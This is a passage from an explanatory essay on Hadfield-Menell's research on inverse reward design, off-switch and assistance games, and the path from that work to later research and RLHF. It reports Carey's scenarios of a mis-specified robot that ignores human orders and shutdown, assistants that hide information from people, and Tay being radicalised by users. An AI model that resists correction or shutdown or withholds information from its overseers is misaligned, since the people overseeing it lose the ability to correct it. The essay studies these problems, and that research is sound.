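That uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward averages over its beliefs, and on average lava might look harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample plausible reward functions and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. The sampled functions need a common zero point for this comparison, and the choice of zero determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. If the starting position counts as zero, for instance, the robot tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that he discovered this after his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely. The designer has to specify the fallback behaviour because the robot is too unsure to work it out.

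The experiments used a grid world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. In the harder versions, it received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and the designer had not planned for lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

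Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. They also did better when two sensors that had agreed in training gave conflicting readings, with one reading lava as grass and the other reading it as the target. The results with the 50 raw numbers were close to those in the easier versions. But both kinds of robot did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

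No human designers took part, and the robot's caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer questions. The method also requires the robot to consider a reward function close to the true one.

### Errors the robot cannot doubt

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch has to work when everything else has failed, while the argument that an uncertain robot will accept correction assumes that its prior and its reward model are right. If the programmers made a mistake in either, the robot may have no reason to obey.

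In one of Carey's scenarios, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases the result is a loss of 50. Even with the best possible results in the other 95%, the average outcome is −1.05.

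An off switch that the human can use after the robot's first move changes nothing, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by carrying on. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, for an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can take a route on which the human never gets to use the switch. The ten-round test also misses some errors. Carey describes a robot whose model treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly and passes the test, but from then on it always performs the worse action, so it never shuts down again if shutting down was the better one.

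Carey chose the numbers to illustrate his point and does not estimate how common such errors are. But the mere possibility of them refutes any claim that uncertainty about the goal is enough for safety. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that the deference result weakens if the machine is overconfident or the human is irrational. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The machine would also have some slight reason to keep the module. He thinks the CIRL framework could probably describe such a system. Hadfield-Menell took a similar position in 2021, when he told Filan that a strict off switch is one possible solution to a CIRL game and that some situations call for it. He also admitted that a robot sometimes cannot tell whether a puzzling order comes from an irrational human or from something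 missing in its own model.

### Clippy and Tay

Designers might respond by making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, so that it defers far more. In the off-switch game, this makes the robot wait more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also makes the robot less useful to its user, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

Hadfield-Menell gave two real cases in the first Future of Life Institute interview. Clippy, the animated paperclip that Microsoft put into Word in the 1990s, kept asking whether people wanted help and always went away when they said no. It became a joke among computer scientists. He thought this kind of failure fairly harmless compared with an existential risk, but said a system can be "too corrigible for the market," and that companies will respond to that. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, learned from what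 people tweeted at it. Users of the message board 4chan noticed how suggestible it was and deliberately radicalised it.

Clippy is an awkward example of too much corrigibility because it obeyed each refusal but apparently learned nothing from it. A robot in a CIRL game would treat repeated refusals as evidence that its help was unwelcome. Tay is the more serious case because it deferred to the wrong people. The off-switch game has only one human, who is always the right person to obey, so it can't show how a machine should divide its obedience between its designer and its users.

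### A machine with nothing left to learn

On AXRP, Filan raised the opposite worry, that a machine learning from human behaviour will eventually learn everything the behaviour can teach it. The human's decision to switch it off would then give it no new information, and it would lose its reason to allow the shutdown. It would be like the machines that Nate Soares and colleagues studied in their 2015 paper on corrigibility, which have nothing more to learn about their goals. They found that a designer could at best make such a machine indifferent to its off switch.

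Hadfield-Menell replied that people's preferences may drift, so the machine may always have more to learn. He also said that if the designers had set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty was really gone, nobody would need an off switch. This is true, but Carey's point is that the designers may not have set it up correctly, and a machine that is confidently wrong has the same reason to ignore the switch as one that is confidently right. Hadfield-Menell's third reply was that building systems that become fully rational agents in the limit is "probably a mistake," and that AI research should give as much attention to managing goals as to achieving them. When Filan asked whether such systems would be hard to avoid building, Hadfield-Menell pointed to methods that already depart from the model of a single rational agent, but he had no specific design that would keep a well-informed machine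 open to correction.

A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game* contains another answer. Even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may lack some fact about the world that the human has, and so might choose something the human knows to be disastrous. A difference in knowledge can therefore give a robot a reason to defer even when it is certain of the goal, though it can also give the robot a reason not to defer.

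### When the human sees only part of the situation

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and an AI assistant has obtained code to do it. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

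| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0. The expected value is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person's best answers stay the same, but the expected value rises to 7/4. The best assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

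Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, sharing more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the expected value from 1 to 4/3, but the best assistant then asks less often. Letting the assistant send a short message can also reduce deference. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can again always defer without loss, though a person may not be able to take in everything a very capable machine observes.

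Partial knowledge also affects what a helpful assistant lets people see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found three reasons why an assistant that shares the human's goal might choose an action that hides information over an otherwise equally good one that doesn't. Hiding something can signal something more important. It can also reveal what the human prefers by changing the choice they face, though this reason disappears if the human can tell the assistant what they want. Finally, it can make a decision easier for someone who makes more mistakes when given all the information. These results are theoretical and concern games with perfectly aligned assistants, but they mean that hidden information doesn't prove a machine has the wrong goal.

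The original result also assumes that asking carries no penalty, while newer models penalise it. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI chooses in each state whether to act or ask, and the off-switch game is a special case in which the human always checks. The AI's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned and does not depend on uncertainty about the human's goal. It could therefore still have a reason to ask once that uncertainty is gone, but only if the learned rewards are right, so Carey's objection applies again. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the human and the AI private information and penalises both asking and checking. In its version of the off-switch game, the best AI doesn't ask when its private information supports the proposed action, because asking carries a penalty and might lead the human to stop a good action.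 The human then hears only about the cases that the AI considers doubtful, and has to rely on the AI to recognise them.

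## Alignment as ordinary AI research, and his advice to students

Hadfield-Menell wanted researchers who had no interest in existential risk to work on alignment too. In the second Future of Life Institute interview, he said that thinking about powerful AI systems is valuable even for people who doubt that such systems are coming, because "this is actually just basic research into the science of artificial intelligence." He thought the perspective could give them an advantage over other researchers. He also said that alignment is the goal of the whole field and almost any other AI research solves a subproblem of it. Perry compared this with Stuart Russell's remark that everyone who builds bridges cares about safety, so bridge-building has no separate safety branch.

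In the first interview, Hadfield-Menell had argued that near-term and long-term problems inform each other. Recommendation engines and a then-recent fatal crash involving an Uber car give researchers their best view of what might go wrong with advanced systems. A theory of machines that nobody can override also helps with machines that are merely hard to oversee. He thought YouTube would have been much better off if it could reliably detect when its objective didn't fit a case and pass that case to a person.

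The claim about the field's goal is partly a matter of definition. Someone can accept it and go on improving image recognition, since most research divides a problem into parts. The claim about basic science is easier to test, because it predicts that work on extreme cases will produce results about ordinary machines. Inverse reward design partly supports it, since the same theory that described a robot resisting shutdown also led to a method for keeping a simulated robot out of lava. But if alignment is ordinary AI research, its results will also make AI more useful and speed up its adoption.

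### A simpler relative of the real question

Hadfield-Menell told Perry that he starts by asking how his motives make him see a problem differently from other researchers, and then pursues that difference. He tries to stay humble about his chances of out-thinking the people who built the field. When the real question is too hard or too vague, he looks for a related one where he can make technical progress and hopes the insights will carry over. He arrived at CIRL's fixed θ this way.

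Perry cited the physicist Max Tegmark's view that wisdom is in a race with the power of technology, and suggested "amplifying wisdom" by using present-day AI to help people reason better about moral questions. Hadfield-Menell agreed in principle but said he did not know how he would do research on it, and he wondered whether it differed from value alignment. He had spent time on how a machine might identify the features of the world that a person values before it learns how the person trades them off, and this sounded to him much like what Perry wanted.

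Perry offered the case of someone who builds a fire to keep warm and burns down the village. The fire does what its builder wanted, but building it was unwise. Hadfield-Menell replied that the builder had failed to consider some values. Neither found a clear difference between the two, though Hadfield-Menell said an idea can be a useful direction before anyone has the right answers.

This method can lead researchers to study what they can prove theorems about and neglect what matters more. Later work has relaxed several of CIRL's simplifying assumptions, including the fixed θ, which suggests that they were reasonable places to start. Researchers have found it harder to add the question of whose wants a machine should serve. Hadfield-Menell saw this bias in his own profession. He said that computer science selects for people who like "boxed off problems that they know how to solve," and he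 wanted more people from the humanities to join.

### Four reviewers and six sources of money

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, reviewed the CIRL paper like any other submission. It accepted the paper despite the criticisms in the four anonymous reviews, which it published. The first reviewer found the work novel but wanted an experiment with real data. The second liked the "general unifying framework" but called the theoretical results quite straightforward and some of the proofs a bit hand-wavy. The third thought the theory was not particularly deep and that the paper's value depended on how realistic the model was. The fourth doubted the quality and novelty of the contribution and objected to two of the proofs.

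The first reviewer also asked whether the office-supplies example works only because the human and the robot have different abilities. It does. Specialising reduces the robot's total output from 100 to 90. If the robot had the human's three options instead, a mixed batch would never be worth more than the better of the two pure batches. An expert demonstration would then tell the robot all it needed to know, and teaching would gain nothing. But the effect doesn't always need this difference. In the navigation experiment, both players move in the same four directions, and teaching still helped.

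The request for real-world tests was harder to meet, since the experiments in the published paper used simulated humans.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge support from:

- a programme on scientific discovery at DARPA, the US military's research agency
- a contract with the Defense Sciences Office, which is part of DARPA
- the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, which works on automated driving
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley
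- the Future of Life Institute
- the US National Science Foundation, through Hadfield-Menell's graduate fellowship

This mix of funders fits his view that alignment can pass as ordinary AI research, because several of them had no special interest in existential risk. The Future of Life Institute, which interviewed him, had also helped pay for the work he was describing.

### From two recipes to a house in Minecraft

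The first obstacle to using CIRL was the number of rules the imaginary coordinator had to consider for the human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018), which Hadfield-Menell co-authored, presents an algorithm that avoids this problem. The algorithm plans backward from the last move, so at each earlier move it already has the robot's planned response to anything the human might do. It can therefore calculate the human's best action for each θ directly, without trying every rule. In the cooking game, this leaves only the robot's four actions to choose from at each step, however many recipes there are.

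With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a six-recipe game in about 0.3 seconds.

The algorithm also allows for human mistakes, as long as the chance of each action depends on its value. In a simulation with three ingredients and four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught the robot, even if the human made errors. When the human cooked as if alone, the rate fell to about 70% without errors and 40% with them. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether people actually teach the robot. Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs in a pilot study they called very preliminary.

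These games were still tiny. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The blueprint is θ, and it has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this task. Early in training, the assistant placed most blocks incorrectly, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on that prediction. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search through possible moves uses those predictions to plan. The search method comes from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess.

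The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. Simulated builders that maximised reward worked far too quickly, finishing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted human actions much better but built too slowly. Combining imitation with some planning gave the best results, and assistants trained with reward-maximising builders performed worst. These findings fit poorly with the original theory's assumption that humans are rational or noisily rational.

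Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The table shows the number of building actions from a separate test with a simulated builder, and the participants' average helpfulness ratings.

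| Help | Builder's actions (simulation) | Helpfulness out of 5 (people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitation assistant | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | 4.0 |

The real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a participant removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

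This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for real people. The comparison with imitation is less convincing, because the imitation assistant learned the helper's role from only nine recorded sessions, while AssistanceZero practised at length in simulation with rewards based on the true blueprint. Using a blueprint also removes much of the difficulty of human wants, since the builder knows exactly what the finished house should look like.

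### Two results from July 2026

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a human and an assistant who repeatedly play a one-move game and must learn to understand each other. It compares their performance with that of the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight. Its algorithms run efficiently and, over enough rounds, earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what that pair would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same.

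The guarantee holds only if the human also follows an algorithm and the assistant sees the reward after each round. The robot in the original CIRL game does not see the reward.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* instead looks for games that are easy to solve. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The person wants either both new blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants both at the side has to start at the side, while someone who wants the other shape can start in either place.

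Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot thinks there is only a 25% chance of this. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is building as if alone raises its estimate only to 40%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. A robot that expects the person to teach it infers that someone who wanted one block on top would have started there to make that clear, so it becomes certain that the person wants both at the side.

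In games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty, this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies after a single round. The calculation is about as quick as planning with a known goal. But the method has been tested only on this block-building example, with no human participants. "Corrigible" also has a narrower meaning here than in the off-switch debate. It means that a person can steer the robot toward any goal already in its set of possible goals.

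### How much reached deployed language models

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict those judgements. The first model then learns to give answers that the second scores highly. Like CIRL, RLHF replaces a handwritten reward with one learned from people.

Anca Dragan, one of Hadfield-Menell's advisers and a co-author of the CIRL paper, had worked on safety at Google DeepMind for almost a year when she described how the research had changed. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled that researchers used to pretend that a perfect reward function "falls from the sky," and then began learning it from human feedback. She described her own path through her students' work. Dorsa Sadigh was doing "RLHF before it was cool,"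 Hadfield-Menell worked on CIRL, and Rohin Shah studied how a robot might infer what people want from the state of a room. Then, she said, RLHF "happened for language models as well."

She describes CIRL as part of the same movement but does not say that it led to RLHF. RLHF treats people as an outside source of scores, while an assistance game treats the person as a player whose goal remains uncertain. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF and leave applying them to language models for future work. They suggest having one model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the assistant completed it, which would reward the assistant for asking useful questions. The clearest influence on the companies is through people, since Dragan and Shah both went on to work on safety at Google DeepMind.

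Dragan's worries had also changed. Years earlier, she feared that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it had no information that anyone cared about it. By 2024, she could get that information from Google's Gemini. She now worried that developers had no reliable way to turn a model's information about what people want into the objective it is trained to pursue. This is another reason to doubt the CIRL paper's claim that misalignment comes entirely from missing information.

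### After Berkeley

Hadfield-Menell finished his doctorate in 2021 and became an assistant professor at MIT. Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* describes a paper from the end of his time at Berkeley that mathematically models the designer's habit of revising objectives. In the model, optimising any fixed proxy that leaves out part of what people want raises their welfare at first but eventually lowers it. If the designer can update the proxy fast enough, however, the proxy only has to point in a good direction for now.

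His MIT home page now lists him as an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science, and Schmidt Sciences made him an AI2050 early-career fellow in 2022. He still works on assistance games, but they are now one of several subjects. His home page describes research on the inner workings of AI models, on learning from human feedback, and on the social and multi-agent structures needed for oversight. His Algorithmic Alignment Group's 2025 papers include *Open-Universe Assistance Games* and work on deepfake abuse and the risks of openly released models.

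### "Get involved in AI research flat"

At the end of the first interview, Perry asked how a listener could get into technical alignment work. Hadfield-Menell recommended a guide by the safety researcher Jan Leike for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, but said people should focus more on becoming good AI researchers than on getting into safety research. He advised them to get a strong background in mathematics and find an adviser who will teach them to run projects, submit papers and judge what other researchers will find interesting. In his experience, beginners think too much about their topic and too little about whom they will work with and what skills they will learn. He said that research skills transfer, and that for anyone interested in safety "the safety connections will be there."

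The later work on CIRL supports the point about skills. Malik and colleagues adapted general planning algorithms, Laidlaw and colleagues adapted a program for board games, and the 2026 learning algorithms rely on optimisation theory unrelated to alignment. A student who had studied only the safety literature would have struggled to produce any of this work.

Some of these papers also share authors. Russell co-wrote the papers on the 2018 algorithm and AssistanceZero, as well as the 2026 paper on learning algorithms. Jaime Fisac co-wrote the 2018 paper and the other 2026 paper. This overlap supports the advice to choose people first, but it also suggests that the subject has spread mainly through one circle of researchers.

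It is less clear that the safety connections will be there. Hadfield-Menell moved from robotics to alignment at his adviser's suggestion, early in his doctorate and before completing a general training. With another adviser, he might have become a very good robotics researcher and never worked on alignment. A student who wants to work on safety might therefore do better to look for an adviser who already cares about it, which is compatible with Hadfield-Menell's advice but more specific.

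The length of the training is a stronger objection to his advice now than in 2018. His doctorate took seven or eight years, and a student who started in 2026 and took as long would finish in about 2034. For someone who expects the most dangerous systems well before then, a long apprenticeship in general AI research could take up the most important years. Someone who expects slower progress, or thinks safety will need skilled researchers for decades, has good reason to follow the advice. The student can also reduce the risk by doing safety projects during the training, as Hadfield-Menell did. He gave the advice before language models could write useful research code, so a student today also has to consider which technical skills will stay useful.

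General AI research can also add to the danger. In her 2024 talk, Dragan quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that AI labs are "playing dice with humanity's future." People who agree with him may not want to spend years making AI more capable before they turn to safety. Dragan shares some of his concerns and chose to work inside one of the labs, where she can influence how a company trains its models. Training in general AI research prepares students for either choice but doesn't help them make it.

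Hadfield-Menell's success is weak evidence for a general rule. Perry interviewed him because his career had gone well, and interviewers don't ask for advice from people who took the same route but drifted away from safety. A fair test would compare students who trained in general AI research first with similar students who went straight into safety, and count how many dropped out of each group.
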